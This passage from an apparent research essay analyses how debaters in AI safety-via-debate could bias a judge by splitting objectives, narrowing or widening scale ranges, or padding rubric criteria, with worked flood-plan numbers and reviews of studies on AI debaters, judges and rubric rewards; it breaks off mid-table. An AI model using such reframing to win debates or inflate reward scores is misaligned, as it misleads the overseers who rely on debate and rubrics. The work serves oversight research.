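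The verdict can also change under the other explanations of the splitting effect. If the longer list changes the weights by reminding the judge of details, the weights on cost and homes stay in a ratio of five to three, and the wetland plan wins once habitat's weight rises from 0.20 to just over 0.26. If the judge only ranks the items and SMARTER's formula converts the ranks into weights, the levee wins 0.65 to 0.50 before the split and loses 0.52 to 0.59 after it.

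### When the opponent splits too

The levee's debater can answer by dividing cost into construction, land, upkeep and interest. If the four parts are equally important and each plan's score is the same on all four, the levee wins again by 0.572 to 0.552. The totals return exactly to their original values only because each plan's score on homes happens to be halfway between its scores on cost and habitat.

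The weights do not return to their original values. The weight on homes, which neither side split, has dropped from 0.307 to 0.262, and with ten parts on each side it would drop to 0.25. Neither debater has much reason to defend that weight, because the plans protect nearly the same number of homes.

The loss would matter if the judge later applied the same weights to another plan. Suppose the town could raise houses above the flood level for $142 million, which would protect 900 homes and keep 80 hectares. Under the true weights, this plan beats the levee by 0.60 to 0.59. It also wins by 0.592 to 0.572 if nobody splits an objective. After both debaters split their favourite objectives, it loses by 0.569 to 0.572.

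Splitting cost can also fail to make the levee win. Suppose the judge only ranks the items, habitat already has four parts, and the opponent splits cost into construction and upkeep, which both rank below homes. SMARTER's formula gives the wetland plan 0.57 and the levee 0.54, so the levee still loses. A debater who knows that splitting raises an objective's weight on average may therefore choose a split that doesn't help with this judge.

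### Shortening the habitat scale

The debater for the wetland plan could instead keep the list of objectives unchanged and propose the shorter habitat scale, from 80 to 320 hectares, on which the levee scores 0 and the wetland plan scores 1.

If the judge still gives habitat a weight of 0.20, the wetland plan wins 0.58 to 0.55. With the correct weight of 0.12 before renormalising, the levee wins 0.55 to 0.50. The plans tie at a weight of 0.17, which corresponds to about $142,000 per hectare.

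A weight of 0.17 is three eighths of the way from 0.20 to 0.12, so the trick works on any judge whose range sensitivity index (RSI) is below 0.375. In the figures Monat reports from Fischer's experiments, the RSI is well below that level for direct importance weighting and well above it for swing weighting. A judge who weights habitat by how much it matters to them would probably choose the wetland plan, while one who asks what 240 more hectares are worth in dollars would probably stay with the levee.

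Either habitat scale can be used, but it is a mistake to carry a weight unchanged from one to the other. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) points out this problem in all methods that add up weighted scores, including the Analytic Hierarchy Process. If the weights stay fixed, the ranking of the options depends on the choice of scoring scales.

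If every scale runs only from the worst available option to the best, as in the simplified procedure in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the problem can arise even when no debater intends it. With only two options, the better one on each criterion gets full marks and the other gets none. The levee therefore gets full marks for cost, and the wetland plan gets full marks for homes and habitat. If the judge keeps the original weights, the two plans tie at 0.50.

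Those weights now exaggerate the difference in homes. The plans differ by only 100 homes, which were worth 0.03 on the original scale but now count for 0.30. The correct weights before renormalising are 0.20 for cost, 0.03 for homes and 0.12 for habitat, and they restore the levee's lead of 0.05. The government procedure guards against this error by requiring swing weights, but a judge listening to a debate may have no such procedure.

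A debater can also exploit a scale with verbal levels, because someone has to decide how far apart the levels are. Suppose the judge rates habitat as poor, fair, good or excellent, and rates the levee fair and the wetland plan good. If the levels are equally spaced, fair scores 0.33 and good scores 0.67, and the levee wins overall by 0.62 to 0.51. To reverse the result, the debater would have to persuade the judge that fair is almost as bad as poor and good is almost as good as excellent, with scores of about 0.05 and 0.95.

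That is a large requirement here, but a larger decision could require less. Abbas and Hupman (2023), in *Scale dependence in weight and rate multicriteria decision methods*, simulated many decisions and changed the spacing of the scales while keeping the levels in order. Except in limited cases, the ranking of the options was sensitive to the scale, and more so with more attributes or options. A debater who adds attributes or options may therefore also make it easier to change the result by changing the scales.

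A debater can also use the ends of a scale to eliminate an option. The Government Analysis Function says analysts may treat the ends as absolute limits and screen out anything beyond them, but must be careful not to restrict the range unnecessarily. If the wetland's debater persuades the judge that an acceptable plan must keep at least 100 hectares, the levee is eliminated before any weighing begins. But an opponent can easily challenge such a limit because it is an explicit claim about what the town should accept.

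### Widening the cost scale

The wetland's debater can also make the levee's cost advantage look smaller by mentioning a far more expensive project. Suppose the debater mentions that another town spent $300 million on a flood tunnel. If the judge now thinks of cost on a scale from $300 million to $100 million, twice as long as before, the levee's cost score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the wetland plan's rises from 0.4 to 0.7. This halves the gap between their scores, even though the levee still costs $40 million less.

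Cost's weight should double from 0.5 to 1.0 before renormalising. If it stays at 0.5, the wetland plan wins by 0.69 to 0.64. The plans tie when the weight is 0.75, so the tactic works on a judge whose RSI is below 0.5. The debater doesn't have to recommend the tunnel or claim that the town could build one.

Mentioning the tunnel could also backfire. A judge who reacted like the hurried participants in Bondi and colleagues' experiment would give cost more weight because of its wide range, which would help the levee. The debater would have to guess how the judge would react.

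Two small distortions can succeed together where each would fail alone. Take a judge with a λ of only 0.1 who otherwise adjusts fully for ranges:

- With habitat in four parts on the original scale, the levee wins by 0.566 to 0.556.
- With habitat whole on the shorter scale, the levee wins by 0.581 to 0.556.
- With habitat in four parts on the shorter scale, the wetland plan wins by 0.572 to 0.560.

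The opponent could check each change separately, find that it leaves the verdict alone, and still lose.

### What the debater needs

All these calculations assume a judge who considers the listed items one by one and adds them up. A judge who forms an overall impression of each plan should be less affected by splitting. Weber and colleagues found that the effect shrank, but did not disappear, when people rated whole options. A judge who treats one objective as decisive, and would reject any plan above $150 million, would not be affected at all.

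The tactic also works only if the opponent leaves the change unchallenged or responds badly. Debate gives each side a reason to expose the other's errors, but the wetland's debater has said nothing false. The lake shore and the estuary exist, and the plans do keep between 80 and 320 hectares. To object, the opponent must explain why a list of true statements is misleading, using the limited number of short statements the rules allow. Responding with a list of cost items may be quicker and more persuasive, even though it further reduces the weight given to homes.

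The parts must also look distinct. A judge who sees "wildlife", "nature", "ecology" and "the environment" on one list will probably notice the repetition. Four named places are harder to dismiss because a plan could save one and lose another. In the flood example, however, the two plans score the same in all four places, so listing the places separately doesn't help the judge choose. A fair-minded debater might have a reason to separate them if one plan saved the estuary and the other saved the lake shore.

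A debater can use these effects without intending to deceive. Dobes and Bennett, who criticise multi-criteria analysis, argue that setting weights without a supporting theory leaves the procedure open to "both conscious and unintended manipulation". An AI debater rewarded in training for winning could learn to describe its strongest objective in detail simply because judges respond well to detail.

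### Is this just ordinary argument?

A human advocate for the wetland would also talk about the estuary and the lake shore, and few people would object. Advocates are supposed to show a judge what is at stake, and there is good evidence that people need help seeing it.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students what mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students first wrote down their own objectives, then ticked everything relevant on a prepared list of 28. On average, the 62 who completed the task correctly wrote down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6, including 7.6 they had not written down. Seventy-one per cent had left out at least one of the five objectives they then ranked highest.

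More time to think did not solve the problem. In another of the studies, 28 students about to choose a summer internship had a week to consider their objectives, and Bond and colleagues encouraged them to consult others. On average, the students still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 for importance on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of themselves.

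The students' ratings suggest that they weren't just ticking boxes to seem thorough. When Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, students rated it only 2.9 on average. Experienced people also left out objectives. In interviews about the goals of a new software company, 12 executives mentioned, on average, 14 of the 39 specific objectives that the group produced. The managers later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted to achieve.

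A judge who hears "habitat" could therefore easily forget the estuary. Once reminded, the judge could have a good reason to give habitat more weight. A rule against breaking objectives into parts would stop debaters from supplying such reminders. It would also favour whichever side benefits from the judge's first, incomplete list.

But Bond and colleagues tried to make the students' list cover the whole decision, whereas the wetland's debater itemises only the objective that favours the wetland. A judge who hears about four kinds of habitat and one undivided "cost" knows more about habitat but may have a less balanced view of the choice, because the judge may have forgotten upkeep just as easily as the estuary and is reminded only of the estuary.

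We also can't use the ratings to determine how much weight a forgotten objective deserves. The students rated each objective separately, so one rating could rise without any other falling, and the question didn't specify a range. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that leaving objectives out makes the final decision worse. The studies are even further from showing that a judge who reads a longer list will weight the objectives on it correctly.

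A list that helps people remember their objectives can still be a poor set of attributes to weight. The internship list included being more attractive for full-time jobs, having a better résumé, making good contacts and possibly getting an offer from the same firm. All four concern the student's later career, while only one item concerned pay. Bond and colleagues deliberately did not separate ends from means, because they wanted to know what people forget. But a student who gave every item its own weight could count career prospects several times.

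A debater could also remind the judge about wildlife by asking what they have overlooked about it, without supplying four items to weigh. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested several ways of helping people think of more objectives. Giving people category names increased the number of objectives without reducing their quality, as did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. The other methods, which included giving examples, helped less.

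A debater could defend mentioning the tunnel in a similar way. If the town is seriously considering it, the cost scale has to reach $300 million for the judge to score it. Knowing what other towns have spent may also help. But the tunnel doesn't change what the town could do with the $40 million difference between the levee and the wetland plan, so the value of saving that money should stay the same unless the judge learns something about its uses.

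### What makes a breakdown fair?

A fair breakdown should first avoid counting anything twice. Under the Government Analysis Function's rule, the parts of an objective should be the cases in which it applies, not the ways of achieving it. In its example, a training centre can divide "training capacity" into indoor and outdoor capacity, but should not add the number of trainers, because hiring trainers is a way to increase capacity. For the flood plans, marsh and woodland are cases of habitat, whereas "trees planted" and "land bought for wildlife" are ways of providing it.

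Two items can rise and fall together without being duplicates. Plans that keep more marsh will probably also keep more birds. If the town cares about marsh only because of the birds, it should count only one of them. If it also values marsh for another reason, both may belong on the list, provided each weight covers only its own reason. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* also advises analysts to drop correlated criteria only where there is a clear causal link. An opponent who shows that two scores always move together has good reason to ask about double counting but has not proved it.

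The list should describe the competing objectives in similar detail as well as avoid duplicates, because the four places do not overlap and the split still changes the verdict. If the debaters divide cost, homes and habitat into four equally important parts each, the anchoring formula gives each objective the same total weight as it did before any split, and the levee wins by 0.572 to 0.552. The judge still leans towards equal weights, but the layout of the list no longer adds to this effect.

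Equal detail is hard to define. The homes objective may not divide naturally into four parts, and inventing some would lengthen the list without giving the judge any new information. The result also depends on the headings. Suppose the wetland's debater proposes two headings, "economic effects" and "nature", with four items under each. Two of the economic items concern cost and two concern homes, while all four nature items concern habitat. If the judge weights all eight items together and λ is 0.2, the wetland plan wins by 0.562 to 0.557, even though the list looks balanced.

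A fair breakdown should therefore also produce total weights that the judge accepts on reflection. The four-part split raises habitat's weight from about half of cost's weight to about two thirds. The judge should see that new ratio and decide whether it is right for the full ranges of habitat and cost. A judge who had forgotten the estuary might accept the higher ratio. If the judge rejects it, the debater has gained weight that the judge did not mean to give.

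Reflection is not a perfect test either. Right after hearing a long description of four threatened places, someone may accept two thirds as readily as they would have accepted one half before it. The two ratios can't both be right for the same choice, even if the judge accepts both.

Nobody can settle such a conflict by looking up the judge's true weight. We know the true weights in the flood example only because they were assumed. With a real judge, we have only the judge's answers to particular questions about particular lists. The corrected weights that Jacobi and Hobbs calculated depend on their model, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warned that an average over many judges may not describe any one of them. Some judges may not have a settled weight until somebody asks for one.

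This makes it hard to define a loaded breakdown as one that moves the judge away from the true weight. We can still ask whether the judge would accept the cause of the change as a good reason for it. "I had forgotten the estuary" is a good reason to give habitat more weight, and "habitat had four lines" is not. But judges may not know which of these moved them. A judge who gave habitat more weight only because the list was longer could sincerely say they had been thinking of the estuary.

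## What does the evidence on AI debate and AI judges show?

The wetland's debater tries to win without changing any facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI debaters can sway human judges this way in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, but they didn't split objectives or change ranges.

### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models worked from the same story and could not invent evidence. Each spoke three times, first to set the scene, then to argue its case, and finally to rebut the other side.

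The researchers made one ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known bias. They did this for four biases and for each side, in two versions, which gave 64 manipulated debates, or 68 debates including the ordinary ones. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift towards its side (points) | 95% interval |
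|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Made use of the pull of early information | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

If judges would otherwise split evenly, a shift of 8.6 percentage points gives the side using the tactics about 59 per cent of the verdicts. The tactics helped whichever side used them, so they could lead judges to the culprit or away from him. The effect is statistically significant only when the four tactics are pooled. Liu and colleagues planned for only about 80 people per tactic, too few to measure each one well, and found no evidence that the four differed in strength.

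Verbosity is the tactic most like splitting, because the debater gives the judge another item to consider. But an extra reason to suspect someone can be real evidence, whereas listing the estuary separately doesn't add any hectares. The speech with the extra reason was also longer, so we can't tell whether the reason or the length influenced the judges. The anchoring tactic is less like splitting than its name suggests, because it doesn't involve a pull towards equal weights.

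After the verdict, only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the side that had used a tactic, and 11 per cent identified the tactic. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Noticing the tactic may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased. A list of four real places would be harder to recognise as a tactic than jargon or a straw man, which a judge can look for in the wording.

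The experiment may overstate how much such tactics would achieve in a real debate. Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues showed every debate to six AI judges. They kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the ordinary debate, so the opponent never answered the rewritten arguments, even though debate relies on opponents to expose manipulation.

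The questions were also factual, since a judge of a detective story has to work out who did it. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for those who focused on other things, such as motive. A judge of the flood plans has no physical evidence to rely on when deciding what a hectare is worth.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

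Judges can be susceptible to such tactics and still do better with two debaters than with one adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. Before and after talking to AI systems, the participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two systems argued opposite sides and answered the participant's questions. In the others, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer.

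Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

Much of the benefit of debate came from judges keeping right answers they already had. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of sessions with an adviser. When the adviser argued against a judge's right answer, the judge kept it only about half the time.

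These results do not conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who compared manipulated debates with ordinary ones and did not test a single adviser. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, an opposing debater could point to evidence against a false claim. A debater in the levee case has no false claim to attack, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to a dispute about weights.

### Debates about values

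In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer to such disputes by using questions without a right answer. They asked four language models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other before an AI judge.

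All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had favoured beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Even if it is, that offers little protection against splitting, because the debater arguing for the wetland may sincerely prefer it and have no need to lie. A simpler explanation for the result could be that the judge had learned similar values from similar training, and so tended to agree with whichever debater was arguing for the models' shared view.

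The judge's own leanings did seem to matter a great deal. When different debaters argued the same question, it chose the same answer about 85 per cent of the time. Such a judge may be hard to sway on most questions. But splitting an objective threatens only close decisions, and an average over all 145 questions doesn't show how the judge behaved on the close ones.

When Carro and colleagues gave a model a description of a judge whose values conflicted with its own, the model often chose to defend the side the judge was likely to favour. A debater that chooses its side this way might also use the judge's preferences to choose which objective to split, though nobody tested this.

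Speaking order had opposite effects in the two debate experiments. Carro and colleagues' AI judge favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns. Liu and colleagues' human judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder.

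The finding about the AI judge may also be out of date. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares older and newer AI judges on several biases. On its measure, the effect of position was 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but between 1 and 6 for five judges from 2026. The effect of sentiment did not shrink in the same way. It was 17 and 30 for the older models and between 29 and 38 for the newer ones. We therefore can't infer much about one bias from progress on another, and we can't assume that newer judges are immune to splitting.

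### Do more claims persuade more?

Splitting the habitat objective turns one statement about hectares into four. There is good evidence that the number of claims matters in persuasion, but it comes from conversations without an opponent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

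The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers. In a later experiment, debaters who had practised against the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about the same length and speed as a debater's. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for debaters. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

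Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, at 75 per cent. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a person cares about, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The second reason resembles the case of a judge who is reminded of the estuary, and the third that of a judge who gives habitat more weight because it has four lines. The experiments don't separate these three explanations. Limiting the AI also changed the length and speed of its messages, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

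The AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. But five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The initial effect matters more for a debate that ends in an immediate verdict.

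None of these conversations had a second persuader who could answer the first. In the debate game, both sides are AI systems and the rules limit their statements, so neither should gain from being faster than a human. But a limit on length would not stop a debater from splitting an objective, because naming four places takes only a few more words than saying "habitat".

### Splitting a criterion in a rubric

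AI judges often work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Developers also use the resulting scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an AI judge checks each criterion, and a formula combines the results:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

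Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. In the experiments, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Gunjal and colleagues note that the formula also works with graded scores.

Suppose someone uses these labels for the flood plans, with cost as essential, homes as important and habitat as optional. The table shows what happens if habitat is split into parts that each keep the label "optional". The plans still score 0.2 and 0.8 on every part.

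| | Habitat whole | Habitat in two parts | Habitat in four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat's share of the weight | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Levee's total | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Wetland plan's total | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Splitting habitat into two parts is enough to reverse the verdict, even if the judge has no bias and scores every line perfectly. Each new line adds 0.3 to the formula's numerator for a plan that does well on it, and 0.3 to the total weight in the denominator. To keep habitat's influence constant, each of four equal parts would need a weight of 0.075, but the lowest label is worth 0.3.

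The effect is larger than in the simplified anchoring formula, where splitting habitat into four parts raised its weight from 0.227 to 0.293. This is because people adjust partway when they divide an objective, while a fixed label stays the same.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote the 7 to 20 criteria for each question in advance, so an answer could not add criteria to its own rubric. Debaters could influence the rubric if the judge wrote it after hearing their arguments. Even with a fixed rubric, a model in training can learn which qualities earn credit several times. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a warning about a similar imbalance in a grading prompt. If most criteria reward including certain content and few penalise errors, every extra sentence may earn another point, and answers become padded and less reliable.

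Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. Because this rating isn't a sum of scores, an extra line in the rubric no longer has a fixed effect, though the judge may still respond to it. Weber and colleagues found that splitting affected people somewhat less when they rated whole options. AI judges might behave similarly, but Gunjal and colleagues did not test this.

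Overlapping criteria distort rubric scores in practice. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, describe two answers to a question about longer opening hours. One explained the benefits and drawbacks, while the other made a recommendation that satisfied three overlapping criteria. With equal weights, the answer with the recommendation scored higher, even though it was less informative.

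On six sets of paired answers, scoring with Yang and colleagues' more careful weights identified the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. This moderate gain suggests that equal weights do limited damage in ordinary rubrics. But nobody had designed those rubrics to favour one answer, so the figures don't show how much deliberately splitting an objective could change the result.

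Some rubrics limit the problem through their structure. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build financial spreadsheets, experts gave each category of criteria a fixed weight. The "Assumptions" category contains seven criteria and has 7 per cent of the total weight. As with hierarchical weighting, splitting one of those criteria cannot raise the category's weight, although it can reduce the influence of the other six. A topic's total weight can still grow if someone moves part of the topic into a new category with its own weight.

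Detailed criteria can make an AI judge more accurate, so avoiding splits altogether would be a poor solution. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers satisfied. They wanted to find finer differences between good and bad answers. Their method also removed redundant criteria and those that favoured a weaker model's answers.

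On a set of difficult paired answers, GPT-4o picked the better one 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric. With a rubric it wrote without seeing any sample answers, its accuracy fell to 42.9 per cent. With Shen and colleagues' divided and filtered criteria, accuracy was 70.0 per cent even when every criterion had equal weight. Splitting a criterion is therefore acceptable if the new criteria separate answers that the old one could not. The four places in the flood example do not separate the two plans, which score the same in all of them.

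### Weights that resist duplicates

The simplest remedy is to delete repeated criteria, but someone must decide what counts as a repeat. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only exact copies. It keeps criteria with similar meanings for two reasons. An AI system that merges them could introduce its own biases. Also, several AI systems in different roles may propose similar criteria because the point is important, and merging them would take away weight it deserves.

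*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers a more demanding test, under which a criterion is redundant if removing it would change the score but not what the rubric evaluates. "Wildlife" and "nature" would probably be redundant. "Estuary" would not, because without it nobody would check the estuary. The test catches double counting, but an objective can still gain weight by being split into separate parts.

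Other methods keep the criteria and adjust their weights. Yang and colleagues ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, then calculate weights from the answers using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. If the model rates two criteria as equally important or as overlapping, the method treats them as equal. This corrects for unimportant criteria but not necessarily for duplicates.

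Suppose a model ranks A above B, and the method gives A twice the weight of B, so A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.33. If the rubric contains three versions of B, and the model ranks A above each of them, A gets 0.40 and each version gets 0.20. B now has a total weight of 0.60 and outweighs A, although the model ranked A higher in every comparison.

Shen and colleagues instead reduce the weights of criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together. They estimate these correlations from unlabelled answers and set the weights in proportion to

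w = Σ^(−1/2) · 1

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the scores, and 1 is a list of ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, these weights raised accuracy on the difficult pairs from 70.0 to 73.3 per cent. Weights chosen by a language model reached 72.4 per cent.

Shen and colleagues' formula reduces the advantage of duplicates but doesn't remove it. Suppose A and B have equal weights and unrelated scores, and someone replaces B with four near-copies, each varying as much as A. If all five scores get equal weight, B's share of the total weight rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Under the formula, each copy gets about half of A's weight, so B's share rises to 0.67. In general, m near-copies together count about √m times as much as the original, instead of m times. Their method would normally delete such copies first, but four distinct places might pass that filter.

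Correlation is also an imperfect sign of duplication, so the formula would reduce the weights of two results that tend to occur together even if the town valued them for separate reasons.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives more general rules for weighting items such as tasks in a benchmark or questions in a voting advice tool. The method places the items in a space where the distance between two items measures how different they are. Similar items then share some of their weight, even if someone added them deliberately to influence the result. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of distance. Its principles include continuity, meaning that a small change to an item changes the weights only slightly, and locality, meaning that a new item affects only the weights of similar items.

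Locality is close to what the additive model requires. If the estuary is near the other habitats and far from cost and homes, listing it separately should not change the weights of cost and homes. Much depends on how we measure distance. The estuary and the upper river are far apart on a map and may support different species, but in the flood example the two plans score identically on both. A debater allowed to choose the measure could pick one that makes the four places look unrelated.

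These rules also don't determine how much an objective is worth. They can stop habitat from gaining weight through repetition, but the town still has to decide to give cost a weight of 0.50 and habitat 0.20.

### Ranges and pass marks

How a judge uses the scale can also make a rubric give too much or too little weight to a difference. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines AI judges that give continuous scores instead of a yes or no. Such a judge can correctly separate answers that meet a criterion from answers that don't, but still put a larger gap between their scores for one criterion than for another.

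For example, suppose a judge scores accuracy at 0.95 when an answer meets the criterion and 0.05 when it doesn't, but scores clarity at 0.60 and 0.40. The gap is 0.90 for accuracy and 0.20 for clarity, so with equal weights, meeting the accuracy criterion adds 4.5 times as much to the total as meeting the clarity criterion. For the two to count equally, clarity would need 4.5 times the weight of accuracy.

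This resembles range insensitivity, because the weights stay the same when the judge uses less of a scale. But the cause is different, because the people in Fischer's experiments knew the range and failed to adjust their weights for it, while a formula with fixed weights cannot adjust.

Yes-or-no criteria also let a debater influence the result by choosing the pass mark, even if everyone has agreed on the weights. If a plan must keep at least 100 hectares of habitat to pass, one that keeps 101 gets the full weight for habitat and one that keeps 99 gets none. The two-hectare difference then counts as much as the difference between keeping no habitat and keeping all 400 hectares.

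Asking a language model for better weights may not help if the question leaves out the range. *DecisionFlow* (2025), a system for decisions such as medical triage, prompts a model to give an attribute a weight between 0 and 1 based on how strongly it relates to the principle guiding the decision. The prompt doesn't mention how much the options differ on that attribute. Yang and colleagues likewise ask only which criterion is more important. They set the weights before looking at any answers, so the weights cannot depend on how much the answers differ.

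People who answer questions like these barely respond to the range, but we can't assume that language models make the same error. A model might mention the range in its reasoning and correct for it, or it might reproduce the error from the human writing it was trained on. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found anchoring when language models judged several qualities of a text, which makes a splitting effect plausible. But that work examined the models' scores, which can be biased even when their weights aren't.

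In Rahman and colleagues' second study, AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without such backgrounds. The judges decided whether factual claims were true, so these results don't show how they would weigh cost against habitat.

A direct test would give a language model the same flood plans twice, once with habitat as a single objective and once with it split into four parts, and compare the total weight habitat receives. A similar test would change the habitat range from 400 hectares to 240 and calculate the model's RSI. None of these studies reports either comparison, so we can't tell from them whether AI judges make the same two errors as people. They show only that a judge who avoids both errors can still reach a distorted verdict if a fixed formula adds up the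 scores.

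## How could a reframing be caught and corrected?

Researchers have tested several ways to correct people's weighting errors. None of these tests included a debater who wanted the error to go uncorrected, so checks designed for a debate are still only proposals.

### Warning and training the judge

The easiest remedy is to explain the splitting effect to judges and ask them to avoid it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training in a real case about regulating a lake-river system. Local residents and university students weighted attributes in value trees with different structures. Most of the students avoided the splitting effect, but nearly all the residents showed it, and the total weight they gave an objective grew in proportion to the number of parts it was split into.

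Splitting an objective would have a very large effect if its total points grew in proportion to the number of parts. Suppose a resident gives 50 points to cost, 30 to homes and 20 to habitat. If someone then splits habitat into four places and the resident gives each place 20 points, habitat's weight rises from 0.20 to 80/160, or 0.50. The same split raised it only from 0.227 to 0.293 in the anchoring formula with λ = 0.2.

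The students' success may be less reassuring than it looks, because they may have just made the totals match. That would remove the effect whether or not they believed the total was right. A judge in a debate may see only the split list, and would then have no earlier total to match.

The residents' results also raise doubts about relying on familiarity. Fox and colleagues found that the way options were grouped had less effect on people with relevant experience, but the residents presumably knew their own lake and river well and still did worse than the students. The two groups probably differed in age, education and practice with numbers, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

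Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) are more optimistic. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, they report that biases become less common when people understand the weighting method and know about its biases. According to Pöyhönen, the experiments followed the original studies of splitting and ranges, but with small groups. She calls the findings "very preliminary", and the paper's published abstract also calls them preliminary. Marttunen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that education reduces range insensitivity and that the splitting effect can persist despite instructions. Both can be true if training reduces the errors without removing them.

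Research on anchoring suggests that warning a judge about reframing may have only a modest effect. Reviewing earlier work for their study of trade-off weighting, Sun and colleagues conclude that warning people about anchors, or urging them to think harder, has often had limited effects, while changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently. A developer could easily add a warning about splitting to an AI judge's instructions, but the judge would still have to notice the split, and fewer than a third of Liu and colleagues' human judges could identify the side that had used a rhetorical tactic.

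### Changing the question

In 2012, Schuwirth and colleagues changed the task by asking participants to weight the main objectives before showing them the parts of each one. The weights of the parts then had to add up to the weight participants had already given the main objective. Marttunen and colleagues cite this as an attempt to keep objectives that are split in more detail from getting too much weight, but they don't present it as having been shown to work.

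We have to look beyond weight setting for a controlled test of a change to the task. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, asked 320 people about renting an apartment. Participants described how much they valued different rents between €700 and €1,500 by naming a midpoint, chosen so that a drop from €1,500 to the midpoint would be worth as much to them as a further drop to €700.

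One group considered two low rents (€860 and €1,020) before answering, and another considered two high ones (€1,340 and €1,180). Two more groups considered one low and one high rent, in opposite orders, which is called counter-anchoring. A fifth group got no suggestions. Everyone also answered similar questions about commuting distances between 5 and 20 kilometres. The table shows the average midpoint in each group, where 0 is the lowest rent or distance and 1 is the highest.

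| Suggested values | Rent | Commuting distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two low | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
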